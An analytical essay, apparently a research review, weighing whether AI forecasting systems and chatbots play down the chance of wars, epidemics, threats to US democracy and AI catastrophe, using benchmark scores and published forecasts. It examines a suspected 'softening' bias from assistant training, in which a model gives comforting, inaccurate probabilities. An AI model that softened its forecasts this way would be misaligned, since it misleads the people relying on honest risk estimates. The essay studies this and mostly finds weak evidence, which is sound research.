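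The real rate is probably higher, because this error usually goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent had given a 3% chance to a small military strike whose true chance was 20%. The strike wouldn't happen four times out of five, and the 3% forecast would then score very well. The review concentrated on bad forecasts, so it would have missed nearly all of those cases. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

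Two of the other errors they found could also lead the agent to underestimate the chance of war. It sometimes relied on how often something had happened in the past, even after circumstances had changed. At other times it reasoned its way to a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one. Both errors can occur whether or not the outcome is bad. In one of the paper's main examples, the agent gave only a 30% chance that the lower house of Brazil's Congress would pass a recycling and waste bill, which the house approved two weeks later. The agent had noticed the bill's long history of delays, but not that Brazil was about to host a climate summit and wanted an achievement to present there.

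The agent could also be too pessimistic. It gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would start a new nationwide strike, and 75% when Liptay and colleagues ran it again. The stronger system gave 30%, and no such strike took place. The agent had treated a union leader's threat that there would be "no going back" as a commitment, when it was probably a bargaining tactic. The same mistake in an international crisis would lead the agent to overestimate the chance of war whenever leaders threatened it.

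Limited evidence also suggests that low forecasts weren't typical of these agents. Liptay and colleagues say that the leading agents' calibration curves sag, which on a graph drawn in the usual way means that events happened less often than the agents predicted. But the curves combine all subjects, so they can't show whether forecasts of military action were too high or too low.

FutureSearch advises people to spell out the range of outcomes they have in mind. Someone worried about a conflict could ask separately about a full invasion, a bombing campaign and a single drone strike. If those probabilities add up to much more than the probability given for "any attack", the "any attack" forecast may have left out the milder possibilities, though a bias toward answering yes to the separate questions could also explain the gap.

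Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's best model. In a newer benchmark that FutureSearch ran between June and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116 on yes/no questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.8. FutureSearch has not yet published the accompanying paper, so we don't know whether the newer models still estimate the probability of only the most extreme version of an event.

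## Epidemics and other runaway trends

In the main study of epidemic forecasts, Merrill and colleagues gave about 30 models the early part of a rising curve and asked how it would continue. At long range, the more capable models tended to have larger average errors because they sometimes extended the growth to absurdly high numbers. A forecast of measles cases, unlike a probability, can be wrong by any amount, so a few extreme forecasts can greatly raise the average error. Predicting too many infections is the opposite of softening, but these errors seem to have little to do with disease, since the models mostly saw unlabeled numbers and the result was similar for house prices.

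### Five quantiles and one score

Merrill and colleagues asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, also called quantiles, of each forecast. If a model forecasts a state's weekly measles cases as 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, it is giving a 10% chance of fewer than 50 cases, a 50% chance of more than 200, and a 10% chance of more than 800.

The score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

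CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be z or less, and y is the number that occurred. The term 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if y was z or less, and 0 otherwise. For any single z, the squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the number will be z or less. CRPS adds up those scores over every possible z. A lower CRPS is better, and it is in the same units as the forecast, such as cases. If a forecaster predicts one number with complete certainty, CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

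CRPS can also be broken down into a penalty for each quantile, called the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each case by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each case by which it is too high. The table compares two invented forecasts that differ only in their 90th percentile, for an outcome of 200 cases.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 800 | 80,000 |
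| Penalty for the 90th percentile | 60 | 7,980 |
| Total penalty for the other four quantiles | 90 | 90 |
| Brier score for "Will there be more than 400 cases?" | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Both forecasts give a 25% chance of more than 400 cases, so they score the same on a yes-or-no question at that threshold. But forecast B scores very poorly on CRPS.

### Where more capable models did worse

The cleanest test used simulated epidemics. In the standard SIR model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and each day's new infections equal β × S × I / N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, S / N is close to 1, so infections grow by a steady percentage each day.

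Merrill and colleagues generated 50 such epidemics in populations of 100,000 to 1 million. The models received the first 60 days as plain numbers and forecast up to 210 more days. Between day 70 and day 149, a simulated public health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The first 60 days of data contained no sign of it. For comparison, the models also forecast series that grew in a straight line and then crashed.

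The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy, measured by CRPS, and capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models is always the more accurate, and −1 would mean that it is always the less accurate.

| Series | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
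| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |

Capable models did better on the straight-line series, so a crash alone doesn't make them do worse. They also did better (+0.70) when the drop was permanent. They do worse when growth speeds up and then stops. A forecast that continues a 5% daily rise for 210 days multiplies the starting number by about 28,000, while one that continues a 10% daily rise multiplies it by about 490 million. Misjudging the slope of a straight line leads to a much smaller error, because that error grows only in proportion to time.

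The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series can't show how often this happens in practice, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the trends had broken. A better guide is their measles data, which cover 1,339 seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. They showed the models 12 weeks of cases from the start of each rise. The sample was still not quite random. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note in a follow-up, *ForecastBench-Sim*, that it includes only sufficiently large outbreaks, and that the full season was used to pick a starting point before the peak.

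The measles correlation is also fragile. At 16 weeks it was −0.40, but leaving out three Mistral models halved it to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. Those three had average errors of roughly 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Grok model had average errors above 100,000. A few models with very large errors therefore strongly affect the result.

Influenza showed no such effect. Its correlation of +0.14 is indistinguishable from zero. So is the correlation of +0.22 for explosive flu epidemics between 1919 and 1951, which only seven models forecast. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the effect would depend on accelerating growth, not on disease itself. They suggest that even the explosive flu epidemics didn't overshoot enough to trigger it.

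### A few enormous forecasts among many low ones

Most of the problem comes from the 90th percentile. In measles forecasts two weeks ahead, more capable models gave better 90th percentiles, with a correlation of +0.63 between capability and forecast quality. At 16 weeks this correlation had fallen to −0.44, while the one for the 10th percentile changed comparatively little. More capable models set the top of their range higher, and sometimes far too high.

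At 16 weeks, the models usually predicted far too few measles cases. Only 10% of outcomes fell below the median forecast, when half should have, and only 21% fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. A minority of forecasts were far too high, and these dominated the average error. More capable models were less prone to predicting too few cases, since more outcomes fell below their 90th percentile.

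Softening cannot explain the many low forecasts in this test, because nothing in the models' input identified the numbers as measles cases. Lee and colleagues also found the same error in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. At the longest range, 55.8% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, compared with 82.3% for measles and at most 25% for a calibrated forecaster. The models underestimated growth in eight of the nine kinds of quantity in the game. These included cities lost and destroyed, but also technologies discovered and cities founded, for which softening would not have produced low forecasts.

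Yes-or-no scoring does not reveal the runaway forecasts. Merrill and colleagues turned the same measles forecasts into probabilities that cases would exceed each of nine thresholds, from low to high. At 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55. This makes sense if most forecasts were too low, because raising the upper end of the range then corrects the probability of a large outbreak, and the Brier score does not depend on how far above the threshold that upper end goes.

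The score that matters depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital that orders enough beds to cover the forecast's 90th percentile needs that number to be realistic, and one a thousand times too high would serve it badly. Someone who asks a chatbot whether measles cases will pass 500 only needs a good probability, and on these data a more capable model would usually give a better one. The study's claim that more capable models forecast worse when it matters most is therefore too broad, but its recommendation to score the extremes of a forecast as well as a single threshold is sound.

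### Size and assistant training in Llama 3.1

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether assistant training makes the overshoot worse. They compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts contained only the 60 days of numbers. Each model continued the sequence ten times for each of 100 simulated epidemics, and the spread of those continuations served as its forecast.

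The table shows forecast errors 210 days ahead, measured by CRPS in daily infections. The trimmed average leaves out the most extreme results at both ends.

| Llama 3.1 version | Median error | Trimmed average error |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B assistant | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B assistant | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion |

The last figure is absurd, since no simulated population had more than a million people. Larger size and assistant training each increased the error, and together they increased it far more than either did alone. In the smaller model, assistant training barely changed the median error but made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics. In the larger model, it did so in 63% of them and raised the median error about 34-fold.

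How much assistant training increased the forecast error depended on the horizon and the type of growth. At 16 days, it hadn't made the error ten times larger in any epidemic. On series that grew in a straight line, it made the smaller model slightly less accurate at 210 days and didn't change the larger model's accuracy.

Here assistant training in effect made the forecasts more alarming. This can't have been a reaction to the subject of disease, because the prompts never mentioned it. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the training makes a model follow more closely whatever pattern it has picked up. A small increase in this tendency would compound over 210 steps, much as the difference between 5% and 10% growth does.

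The evidence has three other limitations. Meta hasn't released any versions from between the base and assistant models, so nobody can tell which stage of assistant training made the forecasts worse. The assistant models were also working outside their usual chat format, and the same training might affect their answers to a worried person's question differently. Finally, these are all Llama models, and the OptimismBench results suggest that the effects of assistant training differ between model families.

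### Does it matter whether the trend is bad?

Merrill and colleagues showed the models five years of house prices up to December 2005 and asked for forecasts up to three years ahead, a period that included the crash. As with infections, more capable models did worse, presumably because they continued the boom. That forecast would have reassured a homeowner, whereas the equivalent forecast of infections would have frightened a health official.

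A tendency to comfort people would lower forecasts of infections and raise forecasts of house prices, and a tendency to alarm them would do the opposite. Trend-following makes both too high, which fits the results better. It could also produce either error regardless of what the numbers represent. Among the FreeCiv questions in the original study, the reversal was strongest for the size of a civilisation's treasury, which isn't a distressing subject.

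Tests without labels can't show whether a model would change its forecast if the prompt identified the numbers as infections, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the tests with labels. When the prompt named the country and the start date, the correlation for COVID-19 went from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models became the better forecasters. Naming the city and the price index raised the correlation for house prices by 0.86, to above zero. Labels also raised the correlation by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, but made no difference for hyperinflation.

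How much the labels helped didn't depend on how bad the outcome was. They helped about equally with COVID-19, where the runaway forecast was alarming, and with house prices, where it was comforting, but they didn't help with hyperinflation, which is as alarming as COVID-19. Knowledge of what happened may explain part of the improvement. For example, a model told that it is looking at Italy in early 2020 may remember the rest of the curve. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because models also knew about the hyperinflation. When the researchers asked four models directly about the 12 hyperinflation episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

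In one forecast based on Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then added "But following the trend" and gave a median about seven million times too high. A general warning that the current trend "may or may not continue" did not reliably help either. It weakened the effect for house prices but left the correlation at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation.

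These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a label raised or lowered the average forecast. Lee and colleagues measured this more directly for measles, using a smaller set of matched forecasts. At 20 weeks, 85.5% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile when the numbers had no label, compared with 91.8% when the prompt identified the disease. The models therefore tended to set that percentile lower when the prompt named the disease.

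The lower forecasts for series labeled as epidemics could be a result of softening, but they could also reflect the usual course of epidemics, which peak and decline. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure how much a label lowers forecasts for a boom that people welcome, such as rising house prices. If labels lowered those forecasts just as much, the effect would probably come from patterns in how trends end. Softening would be a better explanation if labels lowered only the forecasts of disease.

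More capable models forecast epidemics more accurately when they had a proper description of the outbreak, so greater capability doesn't always make these forecasts worse. Lee and colleagues simulated outbreaks among 5,000 people and gave 24 models a report that included the disease's parameters and the infections over the first 20 days. The models then forecast new infections by day 40 and day 60. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.75, and +0.67 when the prompt added a vaccination campaign. Only 5,000 people could be infected, so a realistic forecast couldn't reach the millions, and the horizons were much shorter than 210 days. Even so, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard SIR calculation using the same report.

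### The chance of a new outbreak

All of these tests start with an outbreak already under way. Someone worried about the next pandemic is more likely to ask whether one will start, which is a question about a rare event. No one seems to have published a large set of such chatbot forecasts scored against what happened.

Simulations offer some indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues ran Micropolis, a version of the game SimCity with random disasters, 1,000 times from each starting point to estimate the true probability of each event. For 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less.

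The overestimates come partly from how the researchers chose the questions. The models saw only a written report, not the full state of the game, and a forecaster with incomplete information tends to overestimate events that someone else has selected for being unlikely. The prompt also affected the forecasts. In a test of eight models, the average overestimate was about 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question and 7 points when it contained 50. The instructions used 0.65 and 0.03 as sample answers, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to almost a quarter of the single-question prompts. A model that copied a sample answer could rate a remote danger as likely without having any tendency toward alarm.

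A real case came up in October 2026, after a laboratory worker in Siberia died, reportedly of plague. The blog post *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) compared three forecasts of the chance that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next 12 months. Sentinel, a team of experienced human forecasters, estimated 0.7% (range 0.1% to 2%). FutureSearch's AI forecaster gave 1%, and Preseen, another AI system, 0.2%.

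One AI forecast is higher than the human one and the other is lower, so they show no shared bias. Preseen also considered whether the World Health Organization would report enough deaths within the window, which may have lowered its forecast. Past deaths can't establish which forecast is best. Plague killed 423 people between 2019 and 2025, and at most 79 in any one year, but even if the annual chance of 1,000 deaths were 1%, there would be a 93% chance of seven years without that many deaths in any year.

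Polymarket gave a 5% chance that the World Health Organization would declare plague a pandemic, which is almost certainly less likely than 1,000 deaths from any source. Alexander discounts that price because markets handle very small probabilities badly, so it may not show that the other forecasts were too comforting. FutureSearch's system put the chance of a global pandemic from the Siberian laboratory at practically nil. Most of its 1% came from the possibility of an unusually bad year for Madagascar's regular epidemics, which someone who asked only about "plague deaths" would not have learned.

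Over longer periods, models have given higher probabilities of catastrophe than experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combined forecasts from four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The median forecast was an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while experts who answered a similar question gave 4.2%. If the experts are right, the models overstated the risk, which is the opposite of softening. However, the question covers every cause of catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence about pandemics in particular.

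The institute's models also forecast harm from human-caused epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* offers a possible comparison with human forecasts. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. But the two sets of forecasts use different definitions, because the institute counts $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. A costly epidemic that killed far fewer people would meet the institute's threshold but not the experts'.

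## AI, expert and crowd forecasts of threats to US democracy

Forecasts of threats to US democracy are useful for studying softening because nearly all the questions concern unwelcome events and some of the outcomes are already known. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has collected such forecasts from people and AI systems. *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) found that Mantic, an AI forecaster, gave most of the threats lower probabilities than people did. Ten months later, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) added two more AI systems, which gave some threats far higher probabilities than the human forecasters did. Mantic's early forecasts look too low so far, but that result depends heavily on a single event.

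### Overall accuracy

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate overall as the best human ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. They had won by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

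ForecastBench provides similar evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so comparing them with newer models requires an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters also receive the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. A system that copies the price will also copy any bias in the crowd's forecast, regardless of how the system was trained.

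These overall scores don't show whether a forecaster underestimates bad events, and the available breakdowns don't help much. In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on numerical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute separates market questions from questions generated from databases. One of those databases, ACLED, records political violence around the world, so a separate signed error for its questions would be more useful.

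Some bots also have instructions that could lower their forecasts of disasters. To compare different models, Metaculus runs 65 bots with the same prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome". If a bot applied this advice too strongly, the resulting no-change bias would come from the prompt rather than from assistant training.

In studies from 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues suspected that AI forecasts were biased toward "yes", while Pratt and colleagues suspected a bias toward low probabilities. Both groups tested models that are long out of date, and neither set of questions was specifically about bad events.

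The AI forecasters that Bright Line Watch used are specialised systems, not chat assistants. Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch build them around general-purpose models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind such systems. The gap can look larger in a contest. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, Preseen came third, while a simple bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Because these companies sell accuracy, they have a strong incentive to remove any comforting tendency they find in the underlying models. A chatbot could therefore soften its forecasts even if these systems don't.

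### Correcting for pessimistic experts

The experts in these comparisons are political scientists at American universities, and 703 of them took part in September 2025. In earlier surveys, they tended to overestimate the chance of events that would harm democracy, so an AI forecast lower than theirs may be more accurate.

To deal with this, Bright Line Watch adjusts the experts' median forecast to match how often such events happened during Donald Trump's first term. The adjustment lowers a forecast of 50% to 14%, 65% to 30%, 70% to 41% and 80% to 65%, so it has its largest effect near the middle of the scale.

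Without this correction, an accurate AI system could appear to soften its forecasts. The experts gave a 50% chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, before 2027. The corrected forecast was 14%. An AI system that also answered 14% would appear to understate the risk by 36 points if it were compared with the experts' original forecast.

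The correction could also be too strong. It assumes that the experts overestimate threats as much in Trump's second term as they did in his first. They may have overestimated threats in the first term because they expected officials to break rules that the officials ended up following. If officials broke those rules in the second term, the experts' raw forecasts would be closer to the truth and the corrected ones would be too low.

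### How the September 2025 forecasts have turned out

In September 2025, Bright Line Watch focused on ten clearly bad events that could happen by the end of 2026. The table shows seven of them, with the outcomes Metaculus had recorded by August 2026. Events marked "no" still had more than four months to happen.

| Event | Experts, raw | Experts, corrected | Metaculus | Mantic | Happened by August 2026? |
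|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities send a current or former US citizen to a prison abroad | 70% | 41% | 23% | 7% | No |
| Government seeks to revoke a citizenship over conduct after naturalisation | about 75% | 53% | 60% | 18% | Yes |
| Justice Department leaders override procedures to pursue a critic of the president | about 70% | 41% | 67% | 62% | Yes |
| Executive official orders law enforcement not to enforce a court order | about 75% | 53% | 63% | 53% or less | No |
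| President invokes the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops against unrest | 65% | 30% | 22% or less | 22% or less | No |
| Government alters or delays major economic data | 80% | 65% | 59% | – | No |
| Government suspends habeas corpus | 50% | 14% | – | – | No |

Some of these figures were inferred from others. For most events, Bright Line Watch gives the median of three forecasts (corrected expert, Metaculus and Mantic). For the case against a critic, the median is 62%, which must be Mantic's forecast because the experts gave 41% and Metaculus 67%. For other events, the median only sets an upper limit on Mantic's forecast. The raw expert forecasts marked "about" were calculated by reversing the correction.

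The correction has worked fairly well so far. Across the seven events, the raw expert forecasts average 69% and the corrected ones 42%, while two of the seven (29%) had happened by August. The correction reduces the signed error from about +41 points to +14 and improves the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.22. But if the order to ignore a court and the interference with economic data had also happened by the end of the year, the corrected forecasts would have been about 15 points too low.

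All the sources can be compared on five of the events. Where the table gives only an upper limit, the calculation below covers every possible value.

| Source | Signed error so far | Brier score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, raw | +31 points | 0.33 |
| Experts, corrected | +4 points | 0.22 |
| Metaculus | +3 to +7 points | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| Mantic | −23 to −8 points | 0.16 to 0.23 |

Mantic's average forecast was too low whatever the missing figures are, and any further bad events would widen the gap. Of the results in these surveys, this one looks most like softening. However, much of the error comes from the question about revoking citizenship, where Mantic forecast only 18%. Without that question, Mantic's signed error could be anywhere from −8 to +11 points. The selection isn't neutral either, because Bright Line Watch singled out that question and the one about foreign prisons as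 the two on which Mantic and the experts disagreed most.

Another possible cause of Mantic's low forecasts is its reliance on the historical record. Its reasoning repeatedly cites precedents and how often similar events have occurred, and most of these events have been rare in the United States. A forecaster who relies on the country's long-run record will give low probabilities even to events that have recently become more likely. This is a form of no-change bias, which can't be distinguished from softening on these ten questions.

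Mantic also gave a 62% chance that Justice Department leaders would override normal procedures to pursue a critic, 21 points above the corrected expert forecast. By September 2025, there was plenty of recent news about investigations of the president's opponents, so a forecaster following current events had a reason to depart from the historical record. A general reluctance to predict bad news would have lowered that forecast too.

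### Events that had already happened

By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch and Metaculus were tracking for 2025–2026 had happened. They included mass pardons for people linked to the president, new limits on voting, and the murder or attempted murder of at least two judges or legislators. Metaculus forecasters had given very low probabilities to two of the 11 events, and AI systems helped show that both had already happened.

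One of these questions asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for the House of Representatives in January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty. Preseen and FutureSearch both noticed that this met the criteria, while the Metaculus forecast was still 7%. The other question asked whether a government department would give a firm a benefit worth $100 million after $1 million had gone to a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. FutureSearch cited a contract for GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a political committee linked to Trump.

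On four other questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave a high probability on the grounds that past events might already count, but Bright Line Watch did not consider the evidence sufficient. The table shows all six questions. "No" again means that the event had not been confirmed by August.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
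| Senior military leader enters politics | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| Firm gets $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | No |
| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition politician | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | No |
| Government alters or delays major economic data | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | No |
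| Executive official orders law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | No |
| **Signed error so far** | −15 | −13 | +47 | +40 | |
| **Brier score so far** | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.32 | |

FutureSearch and Metaculus have the same Brier score on these questions, although FutureSearch's forecasts were 40 points too high and Metaculus's were 15 points too low. Preseen and FutureSearch show no sign of softening their forecasts here. A system that softens distressing forecasts could have repeated the crowd's 7% instead of reporting that the event had already happened.

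But these figures provide little evidence of how well the systems predict the future, because all six questions depend on whether something in the past satisfied the rules, and they are among the questions on which people and AI systems disagreed most. A forecaster can judge political risk very well and still misread a rule about what counts as delaying economic data.

The forecasts also come from different dates. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows that Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July, while most of the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. The chance of an event that hasn't yet happened usually falls as the deadline approaches. For example, an event with a constant daily risk and a 42% chance in mid-June of happening by the end of December would have about a 32% chance on 11 August if it hadn't happened by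 then.

### Losing candidates who refuse to concede

Softening would push the AI forecasts down, but on one question the AI systems gave higher probabilities than people did. The question was whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast 17%, while Preseen gave 26%, FutureSearch 37% and Mantic 42%.

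Different forecast dates can't explain much of this gap, since the refusals could only come after an election that was still months away when everyone made their forecasts. Hedging could explain it, but the AI systems didn't hedge consistently. They gave only a 5% to 9% chance that the president's net worth would reach four times what it was before he took office, compared with 33% on Metaculus. They also gave a 4% to 6% chance that the Justice Department would decline to act on a criminal contempt referral involving an official who had served under the president, compared with 24% on Metaculus.

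Bright Line Watch published these forecasts before the election, and even knowing the result would not be enough to show which group had the better estimate. If fewer than two candidates refused to concede, the Metaculus forecast would score 0.03 and the median AI forecast 0.14 (lower is better). If two or more refused, the scores would be 0.69 and 0.40.

### Forecasts for 2027–2028

The AI systems and the human crowd agree much more about 2027–2028, for which no past event can count. The correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median AI forecast is 0.88 for these questions, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. It is high partly because nearly everyone expects events that had already happened once to happen again. Among events that had not yet happened, the correlation is 0.65.

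The three AI systems disagree about how likely these threats are. Across the 2027–2028 questions, FutureSearch's forecasts average 42%, Mantic's 34% and Preseen's 31%. The events are the same, so at least some of these averages must be wrong, but we won't know which until the end of 2028. If assistant training has biased the underlying models toward comforting forecasts, the bias isn't strong enough to make the three systems agree.

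The median AI forecast differs from the Metaculus forecast by at least 20 points on eight questions, and is lower on five of them and higher on three. That count slightly exaggerates the tendency toward lower forecasts, because some Metaculus forecasts leave room for a 20-point difference in only one direction. For example, Metaculus gives a 95% chance that at least ten people affiliated with the president will receive pardons or commutations, and no forecast can be 20 points higher than that.

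Political violence is probably the most distressing of the eight subjects. Metaculus gives a 79% chance that private individuals or groups will murder or try to murder at least two judges or legislators. Mantic's 50% and Preseen's 27% might suggest softening, but FutureSearch gives 87%. Preseen is also well below the crowd, at 31% against 66%, on a question that involves no violence, whether the president's net worth will quadruple.

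Many of these differences more likely come from the choice of historical evidence. Bright Line Watch found that the systems often relied on different periods in their written reasoning. A forecaster judging whether the government would prosecute its opponents, for example, could look at the decades since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s or only at 2025 and 2026. The longer period gives a much lower probability. Neither choice is obviously right, since two years are a small sample but earlier governments behaved differently.

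The Metaculus crowd gives a 45% chance that Trump or another official will direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The AI systems give between 11% and 17%, and the corrected expert forecast is also far below the crowd's, at no more than 24%. If the correction is sound, the crowd is too pessimistic on this question and the AI systems are not playing down the risk.

The forecasts are even closer on whether a leading opposition politician will face criminal charges. The experts gave a 79% chance that charges would follow an announced investigation or prosecution. Bright Line Watch multiplied this by the chance of an announcement, corrected for the experts' pessimism, to get 39%. The same calculation gives 34% for Preseen and 36% for FutureSearch. The 79% itself is not corrected, because there are no past forecasts of this kind to compare it with. The AI figures are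 also flawed, because on at least one of these two-step questions FutureSearch did not reason as if the first event had happened.

Nearly all of these questions are about a change for the worse, but one is about a rating that could rise or fall. In July 2026, the experts rated US democracy at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, up from 57 in the previous survey. Metaculus forecasters expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while the AI systems Mantic and FutureSearch both predicted a smaller decline, to 56. Softening would produce a forecast above the crowd's, but so would giving more weight to recent ratings, which had been between 54 and 60 since September 2025.

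## What models say about AI catastrophe

No outcome can show whether a model gave the right probability of AI destroying humanity, so researchers can only compare models' answers with one another and with people's. By that comparison, chat models don't seem to play down the danger. They typically put the probability at about 10%, twice the median answer of AI researchers and far above superforecasters' estimates for similar outcomes. But the figure probably draws heavily on estimates that people have published, and it changes considerably with the wording of the question.

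### One question for 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 chat models from 33 developers how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each model answered on 6 November 2026, without web access, five times at each reasoning setting it offered. The question has no time limit and comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered it.

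The median model answered 10.0% and the median researcher 5%. The researchers' average was higher, however, at 16.2% compared with 10.2% for the models, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for models and from 0% to 70% for researchers. Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which hides some variation, but single answers would still have had a standard deviation of only about 6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

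More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher or lower. Extra reasoning barely changed models' best estimates, though the highest setting raised the top of the plausible range they gave by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning.

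Kauk also asked for the most likely cause of such a disaster. Models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use by people. If training had taught them to make AI sound safe, one might have expected them to choose malicious use more often, since it puts the fault on people.

### Human estimates of similar outcomes

Extinction, mass death and loss of control are different outcomes, and their probabilities depend on the deadline. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters estimated the probabilities of extinction and mass death by specific dates. The table shows the median forecasts from Hadshar's summary of the tournament alongside the answers to Kauk's question.

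| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | – |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | – |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | – |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | – |
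| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | – | – | – | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 241 models, 2026 | – | – | – | 10% |

None of the tournament's questions matches Kauk's exactly. Kauk's also covers permanent disempowerment, which AI could cause without killing anyone, and it has no deadline, so its probability should be higher than that of extinction alone by a fixed date. The models' 10% is compatible with the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. It is harder to reconcile with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because disempowerment and the years after 2100 would have to account for about 96% of the risk.

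A closer comparison is possible, though it isn't limited to AI catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's four-model forecast for a catastrophe by 2050 was 8.5%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 3.85% for a very similar outcome.

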